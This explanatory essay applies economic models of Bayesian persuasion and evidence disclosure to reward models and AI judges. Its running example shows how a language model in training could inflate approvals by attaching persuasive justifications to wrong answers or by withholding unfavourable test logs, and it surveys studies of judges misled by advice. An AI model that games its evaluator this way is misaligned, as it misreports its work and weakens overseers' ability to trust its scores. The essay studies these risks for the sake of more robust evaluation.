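# Reward models and AI judges as the audience for persuasive justifications

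## Persuasion models, disclosure models and automated evaluators

AI systems usually give a justification with their answers. A justification is any text that supports an answer, such as an explanation, reasoning steps, references or a claim of expertise. When developers train and test AI systems, the evaluator that decides whether an answer is good is often another model. It may be a reward model, which is trained on past preference judgments to give a response a single numerical score, or an AI judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade a response or to choose between two.

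Economists have studied a similar situation between people for more than forty years. A Sender, who knows more, supplies information to a Receiver, who reads it and decides. The economists' models give exact results about how far a self-interested Sender can influence a Receiver who reasons correctly. Whether a result carries over to an automated evaluator depends on the model's assumptions about the Receiver.

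In the example used throughout this section, a language model, the Sender, answers a programming question and attaches a justification. An evaluator, the Receiver, approves or rejects the answer, which is either correct or wrong. The Receiver's goal is to approve correct answers and reject wrong ones, and both kinds of error are equally bad for it. The Sender gains from approval whether or not the answer is correct. This last assumption describes training on an evaluator's verdicts fairly well, since the reward depends on the verdict rather than on whether the answer is correct.

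### Bayesian persuasion

The Receiver's prior is the probability it gives to the answer being correct before it reads the justification, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. A correct reasoner computes the posterior by Bayes' rule from the prior and from how often correct and wrong answers come with that kind of justification. A signal is the rule that links the truth to the message, which here means the rates at which the Sender attaches strong justifications to correct and to wrong answers.

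Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a Sender can gain by choosing the signal when the Receiver knows the Sender's aim and which signal the Sender chose. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The prosecutor must then report the full outcome to a judge, who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases.

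The numbers transfer directly to the programming case. Suppose 30% of answers are correct and the Receiver approves at a posterior of 0.5 or more. The Sender attaches a strong justification to every correct answer and to a share q of the wrong ones. When the Receiver sees a strong justification, its posterior is

P(correct | strong justification) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

With q = 3/7, the denominator is 0.6 and the posterior is exactly 0.5, so the Receiver approves. Out of 100 answers, 30 correct ones and 30 wrong ones carry the strong justification, and all 60 pass. If the Sender raises q above 3/7, the posterior falls below 0.5 (at q = 1/2 it is about 0.46), and the Receiver rejects every answer, including the correct ones.

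| Answers that get a strong justification | Approved, of 100 | Wrong answers approved | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Correct answers only | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| All correct answers and 3/7 of wrong ones | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| All correct answers and half of wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The third row is the best for the Sender. Half of the approvals in it are false, meaning that the Receiver accepts a wrong answer. The Receiver reaches the right verdict 70 times in 100, which is no better than if it had rejected every answer without reading it. The Receiver reasons correctly, but the Sender gets all the benefit of the communication.

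The example assumes, mostly for convenience, that the Receiver is exactly indifferent at 0.5 and breaks the tie in the Sender's favour. If the Receiver demanded slightly more than 0.5, the Sender would lower q slightly and approvals would fall just short of 60%.

The Sender is limited by a condition that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility: the Receiver's posteriors, averaged over all the messages it might receive, must equal its prior. In the third row, the Receiver ends at 0.5 for 60% of answers and at 0 for the other 40%, which averages to its prior (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023), a review of the field, gives the intuition. If the Receiver expected the message to raise its confidence on average, it should have raised its confidence before reading. So if one message makes the Receiver more confident, another must make it less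 confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any set of posteriors with the right average, there is a signal that produces it, so correct reasoning puts no other restriction on what a Receiver can come to believe.

The Sender cannot raise the average belief, but it can still gain because the verdict has a threshold. The Receiver rejects an answer at a posterior of 0.3 just as it does at 0, so the Sender loses nothing by letting the posterior for some answers fall to 0, and this allows it to raise others to 0.5. If the Receiver instead gave partial credit equal to its posterior, average credit would be 0.3 under every row of the table and the Sender would gain nothing. This is a special case of a result that Little sets out for Senders whose payoff is linear in the Receiver's belief. An evaluator that passes or fails answers is therefore a different target from one that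 gives graded credit, even when both reason perfectly.

Commitment is the most criticised assumption. It means that the Sender fixes its signal in advance, the Receiver sees which signal it chose, and the Sender cannot then distort or hide the result. Without commitment, the Sender could not achieve the 60%. If it found its answer wrong, it would attach the strong justification anyway, q would rise to 1, and a Receiver who understood this would ignore justifications altogether. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption with cases where it roughly holds: the law obliges American prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, schools adopt grading policies before they see students' work, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. They also show that no other form of communication with the same Receiver gives the Sender more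 than commitment does, so 60% is the ceiling for the running case with or without commitment. Little, however, finds that the insights from commitment models are mostly technical and that the assumption suits few acts of individual persuasion, though it does suit a Sender that sets up a durable institution with a built-in slant.

A trained language model is closer to the institution than to the individual. With its weights frozen, it attaches strong justifications to wrong answers at some rate, and it cannot change that rate for a single question because the truth is unfavorable. This meets one of the two requirements for commitment. The other, that the Receiver knows the rate, is much harder to meet. Someone would have to check a sample of the model's answers against the truth, make the result available to the evaluator in a usable form, and repeat the process after each round of training.

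The shared prior raises a similar difficulty. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, restate the prosecutor's problem as that of a drug company designing trials for a regulator. They report a general criticism of this literature, that in a complex and changing world it is unclear where the prior comes from or why both sides should share it. The objection is strong for a model in training, because the share of correct answers changes as training goes on. An evaluator that still assumed 30% after the true share had changed would compute the wrong posterior from every justification, even if it made no arithmetic errors.

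### Disclosure of checkable facts

Two older models do not assume commitment, and they restrict what the Sender can say. In one, the Sender offers checkable evidence, which the Receiver can easily test, such as a log of the tests that a program passes. A Sender with a bad answer cannot produce favourable evidence of this kind. In the other, the Sender makes claims that the Receiver cannot easily test, such as a doctor's assertion in Grossman's paper to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Bad Senders can make such claims as easily as good ones, so when every Sender wants approval, the claims give a rational Receiver no reason to change its mind.

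Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and may stay silent or vague about it but may not lie. For example, a seller may have boxes that hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the count, and the buyer can verify any label after the purchase. A buyer who sees the label "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who foresees these inferences does best to print the true number.

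The same reasoning applies to the programming model, with 100 tests of a piece of code in place of the apples. If the Sender knows how many tests the code passes and can attach the log, a Receiver that gives a higher grade for each additional pass should treat a missing log as zero passes. Every Sender whose code passes at least one test will then want to attach the log.

A numerical example of Little's shows how the Receiver's suspicion of silence arises without being assumed. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Senders reveal it only when it is at least 1/2. Silent Senders then have an average quality of 1/4. A Sender with quality 0.4 does better to reveal it, since the Receiver would otherwise take it to be 0.25. Once every Sender above 1/4 discloses, the average quality of those who stay silent falls to 1/8, so Senders above 1/8 disclose too, and this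 continues until only those with the lowest possible quality have nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this process unravelling, and the only belief that survives every round is the sceptical one, that a silent Sender has the lowest quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In every equilibrium in which the buyer takes each report seriously, the salesman withholds nothing that matters to the purchase. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as extreme scepticism, and acknowledges that it requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is holding something back, so that even the statement "I have reported everything I know" can be verified.

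That requirement often fails. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that shows investors its recent returns. Investors who do not know when the fund's trading record began cannot tell a young fund from an older one that has cut off its bad early months. Jiang traces a line of work back to Dye (1985) and Shin (2003) which finds that full disclosure breaks down when the Receiver does not know how much evidence the Sender has and the Sender cannot prove that it has no more. A language model that reports one successful test run may have made one attempt or twenty. If it reports none, it may have been unable to run the code.

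Information can also stay hidden when the Receiver has little room for evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always presents the most favourable ones. The selection does not fool the buyer, who assumes that the remaining data are no better than the weakest item shown.

Unravelling needs a Receiver whose response improves with every small improvement in its belief, but the Receiver in the running case gives only a pass-or-fail verdict. In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study what happens when only a few responses are available. In one version of their example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the seller profits only if the buyer takes a premium bundle, which the buyer does if expected quality is at least 3/4. Under full disclosure,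 the seller makes that sale a quarter of the time. But if the seller says only "at least 1/2" whenever this is true, the average quality behind that message is 3/4, so the buyer accepts and the seller makes the sale half the time. No type of seller has a reason to deviate, because those above 3/4 already make the sale and those below 1/2 cannot truthfully send the message.

Full disclosure is also possible in that setting, because a buyer who read "at least 1/2" as exactly 1/2 would force the best sellers to prove themselves. When an evaluator can only approve or reject, the outcome therefore depends on how the Receiver reads a vague message, and the claim that scepticism forces full disclosure is weaker than the apple example suggests.

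### How a reward model gets its scores

Both families of models describe a Receiver who asks what kind of Sender would have sent a given message. A reward model, by contrast, is produced by training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they optimise the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for producing responses.

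The preference data consist mostly of pairs. A rater sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and says which is better. The reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number r. To connect the numbers to the choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

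Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives about 0.73, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training searches for the network weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this means minimising −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the pairs. Each pair raises the winner's score relative to the loser's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly changes the weights.

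A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes a version in which a single linear layer on top of the model's final internal representation produces a score instead of the next word. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the same general design, which doesn't require the network to write out a reason for its score.

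The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference the same. No particular score therefore marks an answer as acceptable, and anyone who wants a pass mark has to set one separately. The formula also predicts which response a rater would prefer, whether or not that response is correct. If raters preferred a readable wrong answer to a clumsy right one, training would reproduce that preference. Unlike the economists' Receiver, the finished reward model has no prior about the Sender and no estimate of how often the Sender makes wrong answers look good. Unless someone changes the model, it keeps scoring text by the same rule when the Sender changes its behaviour, so it lacks the reaction on which the 60% ceiling and the unravelling argument both depend.

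According to Lambert, developers now use reward models mainly in preference fine-tuning, one of three methods they combine after a model's initial training. The others are instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning deals largely with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers also use reward models in rejection sampling, where they generate several responses to a prompt and train on the ones that score highest.

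### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge can be trained on preferences but does not have to be. A language model receives a prompt containing the question, the response and the standard to apply, and returns a verdict. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), separates judges that score one response at a time from those that compare two and those that rank a list. Any of these may also have a reference answer. The choice of format can change the verdict. Unlike a Receiver with stable beliefs about quality, a judge may give one response a 5 and another a 4 but prefer the second when it sees them side by side, and it may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C.

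Judges also differ in whether they write anything before they decide. Lambert reproduces a pairwise prompt that requires an explanation before the verdict. The judge prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, requires only a whole number from 0 to 4 on a single criterion. But it also instructs the judge not to give credit for merely mentioning related topics, and for factual criteria it includes supporting evidence, so the judge need not rely on what the report claims.

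The distinction between reward models and AI judges has become less clear. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a generative reward model by reinforcement learning before using it as a judge. The model writes free-form reasoning and then fills in structured scores. The training target for each criterion is the median of the scores given by several stronger models. The reward depends only on the structured scores, so training favours good reasoning only as far as it leads to the stronger models' scores.

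Much of the recent work with AI judges relies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the usual way to compute a reward from them. The judge marks each criterion true or false, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria marked true, divided by the sum of the positive weights. With weights of 5 and 3 for two merits and −2 for a fault, a response that shows the first merit and the fault earns (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375. The total reward is graded, but each criterion is still pass-or-fail, so each has a threshold like the one the prosecutor exploited.

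According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers use such rewards for open-ended reasoning, long-form synthesis, medical question answering and other tasks where no program can check the answer. The judging can be inexpensive. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge's fees for 50 training steps came to about $12. The average rubric score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. This modest gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the best checkpoint was chosen using the same prompts.

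AI judges also score the benchmarks researchers use to compare finished models, and sometimes the same judge also supplies the training rewards. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both to supply rewards during training and to grade the trained policy on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation. *Rubricon* (2026), which trains a model on health questions, also uses one judge for training and testing, but switches to expert-written rubrics for the 500 test prompts. The switch guards against a policy that has only learned a flawed rubric, but neither experiment guards against a policy that has learned which justifications its judge accepts, because the same judge scores the test.

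## What a judge infers from a justification and from silence

A reward model's scoring rule stays the same when the Sender changes its behaviour. So does an AI judge's, unless its prompt or its own reasoning leads it to consider why the Sender would send a given message. Both score text mainly by how closely it resembles text that accompanied good answers in their training data.

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that updating correctly requires knowing the Sender's signal. A frozen judge has learned, at best, the signals of the Senders in its training data.

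### When the Sender changes and the judge does not

Suppose that the judge in the programming case cannot check the code and has only the justification to go on. In its training data, strong justifications came with 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The ratio of the two rates, here 4, is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a message favours "correct" over "wrong". Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

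posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

With 30% of answers correct, the prior odds that an answer is correct are 3/7. A strong justification raises the odds to 12/7, a probability of 12/19 (about 0.63), and the judge approves. When the strong justification is missing, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the probability falls to 3/31 (about 0.10).

This judge reasons well as long as Senders behave as they did in the training data. Out of 100 answers, 38 carry a strong justification, and 24 of those are correct. The judge's belief that an answer is correct is 0.63 when it sees a strong justification and 0.10 when it doesn't. Its average belief is therefore 0.38 × 0.63 + 0.62 × 0.10 = 0.30, which equals its prior, as Bayes plausibility requires.

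Now the Sender attaches a strong justification to every answer. The true likelihood ratio drops to 1, because the justification no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A Receiver who knew this would stay at 0.3 and reject everything. The frozen judge still multiplies the odds by 4 and approves everything.

| Sender's behaviour | Judge's average belief | Approved, of 100 | Wrong answers approved | Right verdicts |
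|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training data | 0.30 | 38 | 14 | 80 |
| Justifies every answer | 0.63 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Justifies no answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

Bayes plausibility fails in the second row, so the 60% ceiling on approvals no longer holds. The judge also gets far fewer verdicts right than the 70 it would have got by rejecting every answer unread. A Receiver who knows the signal and reasons correctly cannot do worse on average than it would by ignoring the message, since it always has that option.

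The same thing can happen to a reward model's scores. Suppose raters compare one correct and one wrong answer and always choose the correct one. In the pairs where only one answer has a strong justification, that answer wins 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the time. If the model has access only to the justification, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this rate to a score gap of ln 16, or about 2.8 points. A strong justification then adds about 2.8 points to any answer's score, whether or not the answer is correct. If a Sender gives every answer a strong justification, the average score rises even though no more answers are correct.

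The damage this does depends on the base rate. At a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the judge approves any text it assigns a likelihood ratio of at least 7/3. If only 10% of answers were correct, a ratio of 4 would raise the judge's posterior to just 4/13, about 0.31, and it would reject. But the Sender could add a second feature that also had a ratio of 4 in the training data, such as a list of edge cases. A judge that treated the two features as independent would multiply their ratios to get 16, reach a posterior of 0.64, and approve.

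Someone who knew the true share of correct answers could detect the failure without checking any individual answer, because the judge's average belief that an answer is correct should equal that share over a large batch. This is harder during training because the share is supposed to rise, so a rising average belief may mean either that the policy has improved or that it has learned to write more persuasive justifications.

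### Biased updating is a different problem

Economists and psychologists have long known that people depart from Bayes' rule, and it is tempting to describe the frozen judge as one more biased reasoner. The most common formula for such biases is due to Grether (1980):

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α.

When α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. An α below 1 produces base-rate neglect, in which the Receiver gives too little weight to how common correct answers are. The Receiver reacts too weakly to evidence when β is below 1 and too strongly when β is above 1.

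If a Sender justifies every correct answer and a share q of the wrong ones, a justification has a likelihood ratio of 1/q. A biased Receiver who knows the Sender's signal approves as long as (1/q)^β × (3/7)^α is at least 1, so the largest share of wrong answers the Sender can justify and still win approval is q = (3/7)^(α/β).

| Receiver | α | β | Largest q | Approved, of 100 | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
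| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 60 | 70 |
| Reacts too weakly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 43 | 87 |
| Reacts too strongly | 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 76 | 54 |
| Neglects the base rate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 76 | 54 |

The Receiver who reacts too weakly does better than the perfect reasoner, because the Sender has to offer it better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, similarly find that a buyer biased against a product may do better on average than an unbiased one. They also prove that no two updating rules in a large class, which includes Bayes' rule, can be ranked across all persuasion problems.

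The class consists of the rules under which the Receiver's posterior is a fixed function of the correct one. If the correct posterior is ν, the Receiver believes D(ν), whatever signal produced ν. De Clippel and Zhang call D a distortion function. When D can be inverted, a version of Bayes plausibility still holds, because the posteriors average to the prior once the distortion of each is undone. The Sender's problem can then be solved by Kamenica and Gentzkow's method with D built into the payoffs. The class includes Grether's rule, several forms of motivated belief, and the case of a Receiver whose prior differs from the Sender's.

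In *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2025) works through the prosecutor's example with the numbers used here and a Receiver that moves only half as far from the prior as it should. The Receiver then convicts only if the correct posterior is at least 0.7, and the prosecutor's success rate falls from 60% to 43%. If the Receiver moves one and a half times as far as it should, a correct posterior of 0.43 is enough to convict, and the success rate rises to 69%.

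Kobayashi mainly studies a Sender that can speak twice. Under Grether's rule, splitting the evidence helps the Sender if the Receiver underweights the base rate and hurts the Sender if the Receiver overweights it, whatever the value of β. Splitting matters because even an empty message changes the Receiver's odds. With α = 0.5, an empty first message moves them from 3/7 to the square root of 3/7, about 0.65. The second update takes the root again, so the odds are 0.81 before any evidence counts. The Sender can then justify 81% of its wrong answers, and about 87 answers in 100 pass, compared with 76 when it speaks once. A judge that revised its verdict after each step of a long justification would have the same weakness if it underweighted the base rate each time.

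All of these Receivers still know the Sender's signal, which protects them from the failure in the running case. When the Sender justifies everything, the likelihood ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1. The posterior odds are then (3/7)^α, which is below 1 for every positive α, so the Receiver rejects.

A distortion function also cannot describe the frozen judge. A Sender that justifies every answer and one that justifies none both tell the Receiver nothing, so the correct posterior is 0.3 in both cases. The frozen judge's posterior is 0.63 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, but a function D can assign only one value to 0.3. Even if the judge's arithmetic is perfect, it uses the wrong likelihood ratio, and that error grows as the Sender moves away from the behaviour in the training data.

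A real judge could have both faults. If it still used the old ratio of 4 and overreacted to it with β = 2, it would reach a belief of 0.87. De Clippel and Zhang also mention a bias outside their class, the neglect of correlations between pieces of evidence. They cite a result of Levy, de Barreda and Razin (2018) that a Sender can get close to its best possible outcome when facing a Receiver with this bias. The judge that multiplied two overlapping features as if they were independent would be making this mistake.

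### What silence ought to mean

Suppose that code passes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of its tests, with each result equally likely, and that the Sender can attach the log or leave it out. A judge that draws no conclusion from a missing log will assume the average, 50. Senders with 0 or 25 passes then do better to leave the log out. (Those with exactly 50 are indifferent, and we assume they disclose.) Code without a log actually passes 12.5 tests on average, so the judge overrates it by 37.5. The judge's average belief over all answers is 65 when the true average is 50, which is again a failure of Bayes plausibility.

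If the judge lowered its estimate for silent Senders to 12.5, Senders with 25 passes would start to disclose and only those with 0 would stay silent, which would complete the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. If the judge's estimate stays at 50, the unravelling stops at its first step.

This judge holds what *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls a naive belief, which depends on the disclosed experiments and their outcomes but not on the Sender's strategy. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked what could protect decision-makers who are naive in this way. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker can extract the truth from a single interested party. For an unsophisticated one, competition between several parties is generally not enough, but it can work if their interests are sufficiently opposed,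 because some party then gains by correcting any mistake the decision-maker makes. In pairwise judging, the Senders' interests are opposed because only one answer can win, but the Sender of answer A usually has no access to the test log that the Sender of answer B left out, so it cannot correct a mistaken impression of B.

People are not reliably sceptical about silence either. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which Senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected Receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many Receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. That condition matters for a frozen judge, which gets no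 feedback unless someone retrains it.

A judge can apply scepticism about silence through a fixed rule, such as counting every missing log as zero passes. The judge then needs no theory of the Sender, and no Sender can gain by hiding a log. The only fixed rule for strong justifications with the same advantages is to ignore them.

The rule is unfair, however, to Senders that have no log to show. Suppose that 40% of Senders, whatever the quality of their code, cannot run tests. The silent group then consists of these Senders, who average 50 passes, and Senders hiding logs with 0 or 25 passes, so the judge should read silence as about 36. Burdensome disclosure has a similar effect, studied in a line of work that *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). If producing a log were as bad for a Sender as losing 15 passes, those with 25 would stay silent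 even when the judge read silence as 12.5. How sceptical a judge should be therefore depends on what Senders can disclose and how burdensome disclosure is, and the text of an answer seldom reveals either.

A judge must notice an omission before it can infer anything from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether language models can identify text that has been removed from a document. Models performed poorly, and they did worse when there were fewer omissions. Inserting placeholders where text was missing improved the results substantially. This fits the hypothesis that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, cannot relate other text to text that is absent.

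*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The test set had 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a version containing an error. The two strongest methods both looked for omissions by asking a series of questions about what should be present. One listed the facts in the transcript and returned a verdict on each. The other used a single prompt, refined by an automatic optimiser, and caught more of the faulty notes at roughly a tenth of the cost. Both failed when the missing fact was restated elsewhere in the note. Unlike the judge in the programming case, these judges had a transcript that showed them what the note should contain.

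### How language models update in experiments

None of this settles how actual language models revise their beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test based on the same property as Bayes plausibility. If a reasoner updates correctly, nobody can predict the direction of its next update from its current belief. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper given its abstract and reviews. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the output and assigned a number between 0 and 1 to the belief expressed at each point. The researchers then fitted the line

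change in belief = M × prior belief + constant.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a correct reasoner. If it is positive, the model's high initial beliefs tend to move up relative to its low ones, so its initial beliefs become entrenched.

When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.103, the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by about 0.06 in a single reasoning step. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely lowered M, which averaged 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides, none of the 18 forecasting slopes differed significantly from zero, but all 18 slopes for paper reviews were positive. Entrenchment was associated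 with worse forecasts. When M was about 0.04, step-by-step forecasts were less accurate than assigning 50% to everything.

Noise is unlikely to explain the result, because random errors in measuring the first belief would lower the slope. The result could partly reflect style, if models start with tentative language and become more assertive without their beliefs changing. A larger limitation for the running case is that M measures only the slope. A justification that raised every belief by 0.1 would change the constant and leave M at zero. He and colleagues also studied beliefs that change through a model's own reasoning, and they leave the response to new outside evidence for later work. Their finding suggests that a judge that writes out its reasoning may become more committed to its first impression, but it does not measure how far a Sender can move that impression.

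Some violations of the property may be short-lived. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Although the model received no new evidence, its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling. Supplying five independently generated answers at the start removed most of the drift. A judge that gives one verdict per answer would give it during the unstable period.

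The most detailed results on evidence supplied from outside come from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave them questions with various kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. Correct evidence should raise confidence, and irrelevant evidence should not change it. The table shows the average stated confidence, followed by the share of answers that were right.

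| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-4o, science questions | GPT-3.5, arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.08 |
| Correct | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| Irrelevant | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.07 |
| Contrary to the truth | 0.88 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.02 |

Correct evidence had the expected effect. Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence, whereas a Bayesian would have ignored it. The most worrying result for a judge is the last figure in the right-hand column, where false working made GPT-3.5 much more confident while its accuracy fell to 2%. GPT-4o did better on the same arithmetic problems, with its confidence falling from 0.92 to 0.88. These figures measure a model's confidence in its own answer, not in one submitted by a Sender, so they bear on judging only indirectly.

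Newer and larger models come closer to Bayes' rule when the evidence is laid out for them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, split trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence. They showed these to models acting as the court over three rounds, with the most incriminating pieces either first or last. Without instructions on how to update, large models such as GPT-5 responded in the right direction to stronger evidence and were partly insensitive to the order. Where the pieces were roughly independent, the large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian answer, and smaller models' beliefs correlated less. Large models could also approximate Grether's rule with chosen values of α and β when a prompt spelled it out, so a prompt can partly determine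 how a judge updates.

But the Receiver in these trials eventually saw every piece of evidence, and a fixed schedule determined the order, so there was no strategy to detect and nothing to infer from silence. No published experiment appears to put a language model in the Receiver's place in a disclosure game like Grossman's.

The closest evidence comes from a market. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), model consumers decide whether to approach model experts, who know which treatment the consumer needs and may cheat. Without any protection for consumers, the experts set prices that often left consumers worse off on average, and consumers stayed away under every objective except one that favoured efficiency. In another version, consumers could verify which treatment they had received. According to the standard theory, they should then compare the expert's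 profit margins to work out which treatment the expert would be tempted to sell. The model consumers did not do this. Their choices showed a general wariness of bad incentives but did not reflect what those incentives implied about a particular expert's behaviour, which is the inference unravelling depends on.

### Telling the judge about the Sender's incentives

One objection to the running case is that an AI judge, unlike a reward model, can read instructions, so a developer could state in the judge's prompt that the Sender wants approval whether or not the answer is correct.

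In simple settings, language models do take a speaker's motives into account. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, told models about products recommended by people who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they stood to gain. They then compared each language model's opinion of the product with the prediction of a rational model that used the language model's own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but lower for the reasoning models, at about 0.7 for o1 and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

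The ability nearly disappeared with realistic material. On 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, three models' correlations ranged from about −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised most of the correlations, but the highest reached only 0.31. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details interfered. A long technical justification resembles the YouTube transcripts more than the vignettes. All these models are now old, so the result might not hold for current ones.

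A more recent test gives some evidence that the problem persists. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download, avoiding a fraudulent sales listing, or choosing which of four code changes to merge. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and sent advice at every step. Malicious advice lowered the success rate by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9.

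The models could tell good advice from bad when asked directly. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by malicious advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful advisers at 0.54. But they failed to apply this assessment when they acted. A warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points. On the code tasks, the closest to the running case, it recovered 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

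Robinson and colleagues got better results by running the model inside a program that kept the adviser's words out of the decision. One query extracted the action the adviser wanted, a second estimated that action's value without seeing the advice, and a third chose an action independently. The program followed the adviser only when its running estimate of the adviser's usefulness exceeded the model's own estimated competence. This recovered 36.4 points overall and 22.5 on the code tasks.

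When the advice was good, both remedies removed most of its benefit. The warning lowered performance by 15.6 points and the program by 17.2. In the program's formula, trust starts at 0.5, and one typical piece of good advice raises it only to about 0.57, while the models' competence was around 0.7, so on a task with a single decision the program will usually ignore a helpful adviser. The subjects were agents that took advice, not graders, and there were only 24 tasks, but a warned judge faces the same trade-off.

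In the running case, an unwarned judge gets 80 verdicts right when the Sender behaves as in the training data and 30 when the Sender justifies everything. A judge warned so strongly that it disregards justifications gets 70 right in both cases. The warning therefore loses 10 correct verdicts if the Sender hasn't changed and gains 40 if it has, so whether it helps on average depends on how likely the change is. The judge can't work out that likelihood from the Sender's incentives alone, because a Sender with an incentive to win approval may or may not have learned how to get it. To use a justification correctly, the judge needs to know the rates at which the Sender actually gives them.

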